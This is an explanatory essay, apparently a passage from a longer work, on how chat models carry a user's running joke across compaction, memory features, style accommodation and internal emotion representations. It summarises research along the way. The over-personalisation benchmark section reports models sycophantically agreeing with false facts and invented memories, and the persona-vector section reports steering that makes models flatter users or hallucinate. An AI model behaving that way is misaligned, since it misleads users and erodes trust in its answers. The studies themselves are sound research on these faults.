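When a chat reaches the limit, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest messages, which would also remove the Minister. Claude's software instead summarises earlier messages to make room, if the user has a paid plan and has switched on code execution. It also keeps the full history, which Claude can still consult. Anthropic says that if a message is too long for the chat, the user may get an error that suggests starting a new conversation.

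Programmers call this kind of summarising compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software sends the model the whole history with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. After compaction, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes and search earlier messages, so it depends less on a single summary.

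Suppose the chat about the Minister had continued until the software summarised its beginning, and the user then wrote "My train's cancelled. Guess who." The model's reply would depend on how the summary described the printer episode.

| What the summary says about the printer | What the model can do with "Guess who" |
|---|---|
| The user's printer kept jamming, and the assistant explained how to clear the rollers. | Ask who, or blame the railway |
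| The user joked about the printer. | Make a new joke, without the name |
| The user calls the printer "the Minister for Delays". The assistant suggested that he was waiting for the correct form. | Put the Minister in charge of the railways |

All three summaries are accurate. The first would be best for someone who wanted help with the printer, but it leaves out the joke entirely, which depended on the title rather than the jam.

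*KVMem* (2026) puts the general point in a formula. If *C* is the procedure that turns a history into a summary, there can be two histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ for which

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

A user who called the printer "the Minister for Delays" and another who called it "Lord Crumple" could both end up with the first summary in the table, so no model could tell from that summary alone which name to use.

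Common instructions for summaries make this outcome likely. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reprints the instructions used in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. They ask for a "compact, factual summary" that correctly attributes facts, preferences, instructions, decisions and disagreements. A nickname for a printer doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. When the model summarises the conversation again, the instructions tell it to prune stale details from the previous summary, and a joke that nobody has made for weeks could easily look stale. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping the nickname, it would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five rounds.

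*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measured how much wording disappears. In one example, a user asks a programming assistant to "use type hints everywhere", and a summary records a preference for type hints but drops "everywhere". The paper's tests planted such statements in artificial 50-turn conversations and asked about them after the software had compressed the early part. GPT-4o-mini gave the exact answer 14% of the time with summaries, and 91% of the time when the software stored the original text in pieces and fetched the relevant ones. On a set of longer conversations between two speakers, GPT-4o answered 60% of questions correctly with the full text, 44% with fetched pieces of it, and 6% with summaries. These are old models, and better ones probably write better summaries, but no model can restore a word that the summary leaves out.

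A summary can keep the original wording. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) describes a summariser that is told to reuse the participants' own phrases. This rule is meant to preserve technical terms, not jokes, but it would also keep the Minister's title.

### What memory features carry into a new chat

In a new chat, the joke can return only if the user repeats it or a memory feature supplies it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory features, but these differ in how they select what to include.

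ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps. Saved memories are details the user asked it to keep or it saved as useful. A newer version of the memory feature also keeps a broader, continually updated summary. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches the history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer. A list of sources may appear under a reply, though it may not show everything that shaped the reply.

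Claude saves memories during a chat as separate topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that users can read, edit or delete. The files cover things like the user's work, the people in their life and how they like to communicate. On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their past chats, and the search appears in the conversation.

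Gemini has separate settings for information that the user asks it to save and for past chats. Google says that when the past-chats setting is on, Gemini remembers "key details and preferences". 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that this feature was reaching free users outside Europe, and that users can ask Gemini whether it used past chats for an answer. According to Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini can also import a summary of a user's preferences written by another company's assistant. A joke that began with one model could therefore turn up in another if the summary included it.

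Notes of this kind probably preserve a user's taste in humour better than any particular joke. "Likes dry humour" is a communication preference, but the Minister is neither a preference nor, strictly, a fact, so a careful memory system has a reason not to record him as a fact. *DyadMem* (2026), a research benchmark for memory, forbids storing the literal content of jokes. If a user says "my boss is a vampire", the system must not record that the boss is a vampire. Under such rules, the printer episode might become a note that the user was frustrated with a printer. The next chat could then have the same dry tone but no mention of the Minister.

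Searching past chats preserves the wording, but the search has to find the right passage. Claude's search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored text and adds it to what the model reads. Such systems commonly rank passages by how similar they are in meaning to a query. "What did I call my printer?" would easily find message 1, but "Guess who" resembles almost no passage. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests this difficulty with conversations in which an early passage implies something about a speaker and a later message depends on that information without resembling the passage. A callback like the one in message 12 is the same kind of case.

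### References that turn up where they don't belong

A memory feature can also bring back a joke too readily. Users of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wanted memories to fit the present situation and mood. One liked it when a companion asked whether the latest batch of jasmine had dried. The question continued something the two had been doing together, without drawing attention to the fact that the companion remembered it. The interviews don't show how common these preferences are.

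Hu and colleagues built OP-Bench to measure what happens when a system uses its memories too much, which they call over-personalisation. They extracted user profiles from long written conversations and generated 1,700 test questions for 20 users, which human reviewers then checked. The questions fall into three categories:

- **Irrelevance** (418 questions): the system brings up personal details when the question doesn't call for them. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, such as one about web protocols from somebody who usually talks about cooking. Others only look related.
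- **Repetition** (882 questions): the system gives nearly the same answer to different questions. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between answers.
- **Sycophancy** (400 questions): the system agrees with false facts, invented memories or one-sided moral claims.

They tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Overall scores were between 26.2% and 61.1% lower with memory. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better:

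| Setting | Unrelated questions | Questions that only look related | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| Simple retrieval of past text | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| MemU, a more elaborate memory system | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 |

The near-perfect scores without memory are almost guaranteed, because a model can't bring up details it never received. The differences between the memory systems are more informative. The elaborate systems, which summarise the user and connect events, generally did worse than simple retrieval.

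Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two steps. The memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after correction for length. Filtering or compressing the memories before the model answered raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but the methods with the largest gains often made the model worse at using memories when it should.

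The benchmark contains no jokes, and each test is a single question. The models tested are also old, and the memory systems are not the ones in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, the same fault would produce bad callbacks, such as mentioning the Minister in an answer about web protocols because a note about him was in the context.

The rarity of real callbacks makes this error hard to avoid. Take 1,000 messages, of which 34 depend on something earlier, as in the companion chats that Behnam and colleagues collected. A system that correctly used the past in 90% of those, and wrongly in only 5% of the rest, would make about 31 fitting references and 48 misplaced ones. (The calculation is rough, since a message can welcome a callback without depending on one.)

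Memory can also keep a joke without the reason to stop making it. Anthropic says that Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health by default. If the user in the invented chat started a new one the next day, Claude's memory might include the nickname but not the father being in hospital. Claude could then bring back the Minister in reply to a message about another late train, when the user no longer finds him funny.

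## How closely models copy a user's wording and style

Besides retrieving the Minister, a model can copy features of the user's writing, such as favourite words, sentence length, and how often they use "I" or "not". Researchers have measured this copying in many thousands of real chats, using methods first developed for conversations between people.

### Accommodation

People pick up some of the vocabulary, sentence structure and pronunciation of the person they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Communication accommodation theory, developed by Howard Giles and others, explains this by social goals. According to the summary in *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), speakers converge towards people they want to be close to and may diverge from members of other groups. The paper also describes an account that needs no social motive, in which hearing a word or sentence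 pattern makes a speaker more likely to use it soon afterwards.

On the social account, if a friend starts using your phrases, that is a sign that they may like you. A model can pick up a user's phrases without any such motive, just by continuing a text that contains them.

Researchers need a baseline to show convergence, because two texts can be similar without one writer adapting to the other. Two strangers who write about printers will both use the word "printer", and almost any two pieces of English will contain "the". The baseline might be how often a word turns up anyway, what a human would have written in the same place, or how similar the reply is to a message from some other conversation. The studies use different baselines, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

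### The convergence formula

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, uses a measure from earlier research on human dialogue. For a feature *t*, such as a particular noun,

convergence(*t*) = P(reply contains *t* | preceding message contains *t*) − P(reply contains *t*).

Suppose a noun appears in 50% of the replies to messages that contain it, and in 6% of all replies. Its score is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. A score of zero means the preceding message makes no difference, and a negative score means people avoid a word when it appears in the message they are answering.

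The first probability can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 1 − P(reply contains *t*). A kind of word that appears in 95% of replies can score at most 0.05, however closely the writer matches the other speaker's wording. Common words such as articles therefore tend to score low, and their scores can't be compared directly with those of rarer words.

### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins applied the formula to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The sample contained up to 5,000 conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese). For comparison, Blevins used two English collections of human conversations. DailyDialog contains written everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu corpus contains technical support chats between computer users.

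The measure covered two kinds of words. Function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations, say little about the topic, so they are a fairly good sign of style. The nouns were the 100 most common in each collection, in most languages only those with at least one synonym, so that each use reflected some choice of wording. These are the English results:

| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words (average) | Negations only |
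|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | 0.442 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.132 | 0.036 | −0.005 |
| Ubuntu, person asking for help | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Ubuntu, person giving help | 0.103 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The human scores for negations in DailyDialog and Ubuntu are not significantly different from zero.

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to users about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns. Blevins calls this over-convergence because ChatGPT adapted more than people do.

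The noun score probably exaggerates how much ChatGPT copies style. Someone who asks how to open a file will get an answer that mentions the file, whatever its style. ChatGPT's answers are also long, and longer answers have more room to repeat the question's nouns. Based on Blevins's figures for the size of each collection, the English ChatGPT conversations average about 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 28 in DailyDialog and 40 in Ubuntu. Topic is less of a problem for function words, but length may still be one, since long messages may get long replies and longer texts contain more of every kind of word.

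ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Its noun scores ranged from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users scored between 0.107 and 0.144. On function words, ChatGPT scored between 0.048 and 0.135, and users between 0.016 and 0.052. English was in the middle, so the effect does not seem to depend on how much training text a language has.

All the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The comparison with human conversations is also limited to English.

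### Models in place of human speakers

Real chats with a model don't show what a person would have written in its place. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) therefore took dialogues between two people, from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, and had models write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards. They could then compare each new line with the original and with a random line from another dialogue.

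The study tested four sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights. Each size came in two versions, one with pretraining only and one that also had instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Testing these sixteen models on three sets of dialogues gave 48 comparisons.

One measure was token novelty, the share of the words in a reply that did not appear in the other speaker's last message. The lower it is, the more the reply reuses. Another was the overlap in proper nouns. For length and function words, Blevins and colleagues used a similarity score. If *a* is the value for the reply and *b* the value for the message before it,

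similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*).

A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5 for length.

The models reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the human had in 79% of the comparisons, and repeated significantly more proper nouns in 35%. They matched the other speaker's use of function words more closely than the human did in 10% to 56% of the comparisons, depending on the type of word. They matched length more closely in 62.5%, but this figure is doubtful because each of the sixteen models has identical published length scores for the films and the radio interviews, which looks like a copying error.

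Some of the function-word matches may also be accidental. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the largest pretrained Llama model asks whether the customer wants them delivered. The model's line counts as the closer match on quantifiers, words like "some" and "many", because neither it nor the customer's line contains one. This model used fewer quantifiers than people did whether or not the other speaker had just used one. Blevins and colleagues think this lower rate explains at least part of the apparent over-convergence.

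Instruction tuning generally made models copy less, except for proper nouns. These are the results for the largest models on DailyDialog:

| Writer | New words in the reply | Overlap in proper nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 70B, pretraining only | 67.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 73.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 27B, pretraining only | 68.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 27B, instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 6.7% |

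Tuning brought both models close to the human level of new words but more than doubled their overlap in names. In the radio interviews, people repeated names far more often (an overlap of about 26%), and most models repeated fewer than the humans did. Every instruction-tuned model there still repeated more names than any model in its family without that tuning.

This result is probably the most relevant to "the Minister for Delays", because the phrase works as a name and the models behind chat products have all had post-training. Such a model may write in its own style and still readily repeat a nickname. However, the experiment tested ordinary names, and the replies were at most 40 tokens long.

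Blevins and colleagues also compared the first line each model wrote with each of the five lines before it. As with the human speakers, the models' lines were mostly more similar to earlier lines from the role they were playing than to the other speaker's. The overlap in proper nouns rose sharply for the line just before the model's, much more than it did for people. Contextual entrainment, which makes any word in the text more likely to reappear, could contribute to this, but it does not explain why the latest message has so much more influence.

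A model that mainly repeats names from the latest message would easily say "the Minister" in reply to messages 1, 2 and 3, but this tendency would not help it do so in reply to message 12.

### Does the match grow during a chat?

Blevins found no consistent rise in how closely users and models matched each other's wording as WildChat conversations went on. A rise would be expected if they were developing a shared way of talking, as friends often do. Blevins tested 32 trends, one for each combination of eight languages, two sides of the chat and two kinds of words. Ten were significant, but some went up and others down. On function words, for example, both sides converged more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese. Only five trends remained significant under a stricter test.

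Chen and colleagues used a different baseline. They took 1,319 English chats with GPT-4o from a later release of WildChat and calculated how often each message used ten kinds of function words. They then measured

gap = similarity to the actual partner's last message − similarity to a random message from the other side of a different chat.

A positive gap means that a writer is more like their own partner than like somebody else's. For GPT-4o, the gap was 0.171 in its first reply. Over the next ten replies it averaged 0.068 and did not grow. (Blevins's function-word score for ChatGPT is also 0.068, but this is a coincidence, as the scales are different.)

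GPT-4o therefore did most of its adapting in the first reply, when it had seen only one message from the user. A longer history didn't bring its style closer to the user's. We would expect this if the model picks up style from whatever text it receives, even a single message.

Users started with a smaller gap, averaging 0.037, but it grew by about 0.004 per message. The growth came only from pronouns such as "I" and "you". Some of that growth may have little to do with the model. Users wrote "I" less often as a chat went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o, but strangers talking on the phone also said "I" less over time. Chen and colleagues think this may be a general effect of settling into a conversation. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had a friendly or a blunt chatbot help people find an embassy on a map. They found only limited signs that people adopted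 the chatbot's style.

Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, report more growth in convergence. They analysed 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Of the 98 measures of style that gave significant results, 59% showed stronger convergence over time and 41% showed weaker convergence or divergence. But they counted a measure as converging if its trend was larger than the overall trend, and in any set of measures some will be above the overall figure and others below it. The 59–41 split is therefore weak evidence that users and models grew more alike. The conversations were also short, averaging 3.4 exchanges. Chang and Wang agree with the other researchers that models adapt to users more often than the reverse.

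### Evidence of divergence

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, presented in August 2026, seems to contradict the view that models copy too much. It covers 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. Meaning converged in about 77% of cases, but language diverged in about 57%. As in the other studies, the AI adapted more than the users did.

These results can be consistent because convergence over a whole conversation is different from matching between consecutive messages. Suppose a user's messages shrink from 30 words to 5 during a chat, while the model keeps writing 300-word answers. Their styles grow apart, but each answer may still repeat the nouns in the message before it, which gives a high score on Blevins's formula. In Blevins's own results, ChatGPT's noun score was highest in Chinese, but it fell there by about 0.05 with each exchange.

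In a chat about the Minister, the model could also keep up the joke without matching the user's style. The user might write short fragments without capital letters while the model replies in long, polished sentences.

Sentence structure shows little sign of convergence either. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how complicated each speaker's sentences were, for example by the average distance between grammatically linked words. They divided each conversation into eight phases and counted it as converging if the difference between the speakers was smaller in the last phase than in the first, and had fallen at least twice on the way. They then shuffled the turns and counted again to see how often this happens by chance.

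When people explained a board game to each other in German, 66% of conversations converged on this distance, compared with 48% after shuffling. In 7,850 English chats between people and models, 42% converged, compared with 47% after shuffling. None of the four complexity measures converged significantly in chats with models, in English or German. At least one measure converged significantly in four of the five sets of human conversations, though in one of these only by a lenient standard.

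A more elaborate calculation gave the opposite result. It counted a match even when the two speakers changed on different measures, for instance when one used more deeply nested sentences and the other put more distance between linked words. By this standard, chats with models converged strongly in both languages, but only one of the five sets of human conversations did. It is hard to say how much of such a match a reader would notice.

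Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which two models talked to each other and their sentence structures became more alike. This shows that models can adapt their syntax to a partner, but because both partners were models, either could have done the adapting.

The timing that Chen and colleagues found may explain some of these results. If a model does most of its adapting in the first reply, a test for a shrinking difference between the first and last phases will miss it. Chen and colleagues measured function words rather than sentence structure, so this explanation is untested.

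### Where the copying comes from

Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes the copying. Many pretraining documents have a single author, whose style usually stays much the same throughout, so continuing in the style of the text so far is a good way to predict what comes next. In a chat, that text includes the user's messages, so the model's reply takes on some of their style.

Models copy a user's wording and style before any post-training, as this explanation predicts, and they generally copy more then than after instruction tuning. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't create the whole effect. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports a related result, that the style of instruction-tuned models differs more from human writing than the style of models with only pretraining. Perhaps tuning gives a model a stronger style of its own, so it adopts less of the user's.

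Models repeated more proper nouns after tuning, which they shouldn't have done if tuning only weakened a habit from pretraining. Blevins and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of pretraining and tuning. An assistant has to deal with the particular person, place or product the user asked about, and repeating its name is an easy way to do so. A model's use of a nickname may therefore owe more to tuning than its general imitation of style does.

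The comparison with earlier lines also fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model treats the whole dialogue as the work of one author. Such a model would not distinguish between the two speakers, yet the models mostly stayed closer to the earlier lines of their own role. But pretraining also includes scripts and forum threads, in which each person has a different style. A model could learn from these to continue the current speaker's style, with some influence from the other speaker's.

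Comparing models before and after tuning can't show which part of pretraining matters, because both versions learned from the same documents. A direct test would be to train one small model on documents by single authors and another on the same amount of dialogue between people with contrasting styles. If Blevins and colleagues are right, the first model should copy its conversation partner more than the second does.

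### What word counts miss

These studies count words and sentence structures, not jokes. Blevins's list of English nouns begins with "time", "data", "value" and "user", and doesn't include "minister" or "printer". Even if it did, the formula would count the callback in message 12 as a failure to converge.

Suppose the user writes "Minister" in messages 1 to 3 and nowhere else in the 15 messages, and the model repeats it in all three replies. The word appears in every reply to a message that contains it, and in 3 of the 15 replies overall. If the model also brings the Minister back in its reply to message 12, the second number rises to 4, while the first does not change:

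without the callback: 3/3 − 3/15 = 0.80

with the callback: 3/3 − 4/15 ≈ 0.73.

The best joke in the conversation, the callback in reply to message 15, lowers the score. A hurtful joke about the Minister in its place would lower it by the same amount.

Token novelty has the same problem. The reply "I hear the Minister has taken over the railways" shares no words with "My train's cancelled. Guess who", so its novelty is 100%, the same as for an unrelated reply. "Guess who's cancelled your train" would look like strong convergence, although it doesn't develop the joke.

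A better measure for callbacks would compare each reply with all the user's earlier messages and look for unusual words that reappear after a gap. Its baseline could be the same chat with the nickname removed. A human reader would still have to tell the joke about the train from the joke about the hospital visit.

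## How a joking tone carries from one message to the next

Someone who has been laughing with a friend about a printer may still be in a good mood an hour later, and more likely to take a remark about a cancelled train as a joke. A chat model might also keep something like a mood between messages, or it might work out the right tone for each reply afresh from the text it receives.

The replies alone can't show whether the model keeps a joking mood or works out the tone afresh each time. No computation runs between messages, so a mood would have to exist in the numbers the model computes for the conversation's tokens. If the model keeps one, the numbers for the cover letter in messages 4 to 11 should still reflect the earlier joking. Otherwise, those numbers may reflect only a cover letter, and any playfulness in the reply to message 12 has to come from "Guess who" and from what attention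 retrieves from messages 1 to 3. Researchers have looked inside models for this kind of evidence, but they studied emotions and personality traits, not running jokes.

### Finding a direction for humour

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find the activation vector for a character trait from only the trait's name and a description. Software writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the model answers questions under both. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses such contrasting instructions for humour, telling the model either to take a witty or comedic tone or to stay serious and avoid jokes and puns.

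If *S*⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, *S*⁻ the set that suppress it, and *h* the model's activity during a response, the persona vector is

*v* = (average of *h* over *S*⁺) − (average of *h* over *S*⁻).

If the activity consisted of just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in joking replies and (1, 2) in serious ones, the vector *v* would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs. Researchers measure how humorous a new reply is by calculating how far its activity extends in the direction of *v*.

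This shows only that the direction goes along with joking. To test whether it also causes joking, researchers add it to the model's activity while the model writes, which they call steering:

*h* → *h* + α*v*.

A positive α should make the trait stronger and a negative α should make it weaker. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

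Anthropic tested steering vectors on two open models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Steering with the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, and steering with the hallucination vector made it invent information. How active a vector was before a response began also predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. The experiments also covered humour, but Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so there is less evidence for humour.

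A successful steering test would show only that the direction can make a model joke, not that the model uses it when a user jokes. The best direction for detecting a trait may differ from the best one for producing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A humour vector might also pick up cheerfulness, since witty replies tend to be cheerful. The Minister for Delays joke is a complaint made in a playful tone, so a model needs to separate the two to follow it. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, give some reason to think models can do this. They took 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and had GPT-4o describe each with a good and a bad outcome in several tones.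 They then compared a model's activity on the good and bad versions.

Part of that difference was the same in every tone. After Du and colleagues removed that part, most of the difference remained and varied consistently with tone. They used this remainder to steer a Llama model towards a chosen tone. The steered text won 92.8% of blind comparisons for that tone, and 98.7% of outputs still described the good or bad outcome they were supposed to. They did not test a joking tone, only formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained ones.

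### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence about tone in conversation comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They computed an activation vector for each of 171 emotion words, including "amused" and "playful", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers removed patterns that also occurred in neutral dialogue, then subtracted the average activity over all the emotions from the average over that emotion's stories.

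The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and asked for advice. As the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only a number in the message changed.

The tone of a reply is partly set before its first word. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from someone who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured the model's emotion vectors at the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" just before the reply, and during the first 20 tokens of the reply. Activity in the reply correlated more strongly with activity at the colon (0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

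The model therefore seems to prepare its own tone rather than only echo the user's. However, the colon has a natural advantage because the model generates the first word of its reply there, and eight messages is a small sample. None of the eight was a joke, and each opened a new conversation. If the result also holds for jokes later in a conversation, one could use the "playful" vector at the colon after message 12 to predict whether the reply will take up the joke.

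Earlier context can also change how a model processes neutral or even cheerful words. Another test used two versions of a message from a user married for ten years. One said things had been "really good" lately and the other said "really hard", but both went on to describe a big anniversary party in identical words. In the model's early layers, the words about the party produced nearly the same activity in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "good" version, especially just before the reply. Similarly, a model could process "My train's cancelled" differently in a chat that began with the Minister. But the party came only one sentence after "good" or "hard", while message 12 comes eleven messages after the joke began.

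Some of the joking tone may be tied to the nickname "the Minister", because a model seems to link emotions to names much as it links other attributes. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while that of the other person's emotion stayed low. If amusement can attach to a nickname in the same way, mentioning the Minister again would bring back some of the joking tone, even after a long serious stretch.

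The model also separates the emotions of the two speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant felt different things. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Both sets were much the same when the speakers were called Person 1 and Person 2, so they are not specific to the user or the assistant.

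A model with only one representation of tone could hardly detect that a user is joking without becoming more likely to joke itself. With two, it can detect a user's self-mockery and still prepare a kind reply. The directions for the other speaker also seem to encode some information about how the current speaker might react.

These findings concern emotion concepts, so applying them to a joking tone is an inference. "Playful" describes how a character feels, while a play frame is an understanding about how to take the words. In deadpan humour, for example, the speaker jokes without showing any sign of playfulness. Just before a reply, the "playful" vector was also less active in the finished Claude model than in the version with only pretraining, so a playful reply probably depends even more on the conversation.

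### The search for a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state and did not find convincing evidence of one. They wrote dialogues in which a character felt a given emotion and either expressed it, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity on that character's words. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

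| What the character does | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These figures may not show a mood that persists whatever the character is talking about, because the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. When they ran its vectors over ordinary documents, the vectors responded very weakly, and the passages that activated them most had little discernible emotional content.

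A lasting state could still exist in a form that the methods used to look for it miss. It could also be implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, which are the stored labels and information that attention uses, and the model would retrieve it only when needed. On this account, an assistant that seems cheerful throughout a conversation activates similar concepts again for each new token.

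A joking tone can therefore stop and come back later. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the same research, explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own at the end. Similarly, the "playful" vector could be inactive during the cover letter and become active again at "Guess who".

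Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found evidence that supports the same conclusion in a different kind of experiment. In *The Assistant Axis*, they studied a direction that runs from characters such as ghosts and bards to a model's default manner as an assistant. They had simulated users talk to three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Then they tried to predict each reply's position along this direction from the content of the user's latest message.

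The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where replies fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far they moved from the previous reply. This fits the idea that the models set their manner largely from the latest message. If they had something like a mood, each message would shift them from their current position, so the latest message should have predicted the movement better. The result is not decisive, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. Someone discussing emotional problems will write emotional messages throughout, so the latest message is also a good guide to the earlier ones.

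On the same axis, "comedian" and "goofy" were among the characters and traits least like the default manner of Qwen 3 32B, and "sarcastic" and "irreverent" were among the traits least like that of Llama 3.3 70B. Conversations about writing kept the models close to their defaults. Eight messages about a cover letter would therefore probably bring a model back from joking to its usual manner, and message 12 would have to move it away again.

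*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) offers some evidence that emotional tone persists. In two small models, a classifier could still detect the user's original emotion from the model's activity well into its reply. The signal weakened over the 400 tokens tested. Anger and fear lasted longest and positive emotions faded sooner, so a joking tone might fade early too. But a reply to a frightened user is likely to contain soothing words throughout, so the classifier may have been detecting the tone of the reply instead. The test also covered only one reply, so it doesn't show whether the signal carries into later ones.

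Blocking attention in an open model could help show whether the joking tone comes from a lasting mood or from recall of the joke. Researchers would leave the chat unchanged but prevent message 12 and the reply from attending to the first three messages and the model's answers to them. The cover letter's tokens could still attend to the joke. If the "playful" vector stayed as active at the start of the reply, the tokens in between must have carried the tone forward. If it fell to the level of a chat without the joke, the model had been recalling the tone directly from the joke.

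None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model represents emotion concepts and that these influence its behaviour. They call this "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) argues that even this term claims too much. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, where the vectors influence the output much as any other feature of the context would.

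Sofroniew and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, suggesting that persistence may be the wrong test for a system that can look back at earlier text. The disagreement is mostly about what should count as an emotion, and a playful reply to message 12 doesn't depend on the answer. To write one, the model needs a representation of the tone that affects its words, and both sides accept that Claude has such representations of emotions.

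### Recognising that a remark is a joke

A model has to recognise that a user is joking before it can match the tone. Tests of irony and other indirect language suggest that models often recognise this, but are less reliable than people at working out exactly what a playful remark is meant to do.

In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected playful and indirect comments from Chinese social media, along with the discussions that led up to them, and turned these into 4,735 questions with five possible answers each. Some of the comments depend on a label invented earlier in the discussion, much as message 12 depends on the Minister.

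| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, on a sample of 300 questions | 90.8% |
| Best model (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 81.4% |
| Average of eight models | 68.7% |
| The same models, without the earlier discussion | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

The drop without the discussion shows how little of a playful remark's meaning may be in its own words. The ranking of the models is harder to interpret. The small Qwen model beat GPT-5.5 (63.0%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.7%), which are much stronger in most respects. Models also drafted the questions, and GPT-5.5 answered 97% of its own correctly. Scores therefore seem to depend on how a question is put as well as on how well a model understands the comment. (To limit this effect, the scores in the table leave out questions that a model wrote itself.)

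Models often recognised that a comment was playful but took it too seriously. For example, an advertisement for emigrating on a religious visa kept stressing how much money applicants needed, and one user commented, "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across". GPT explained this as a strong moral criticism of the scheme, but Hong and colleagues think it was closer to amused disbelief. A model that made the same mistake with the Minister joke might offer to help the user complain about the printer's manufacturer.

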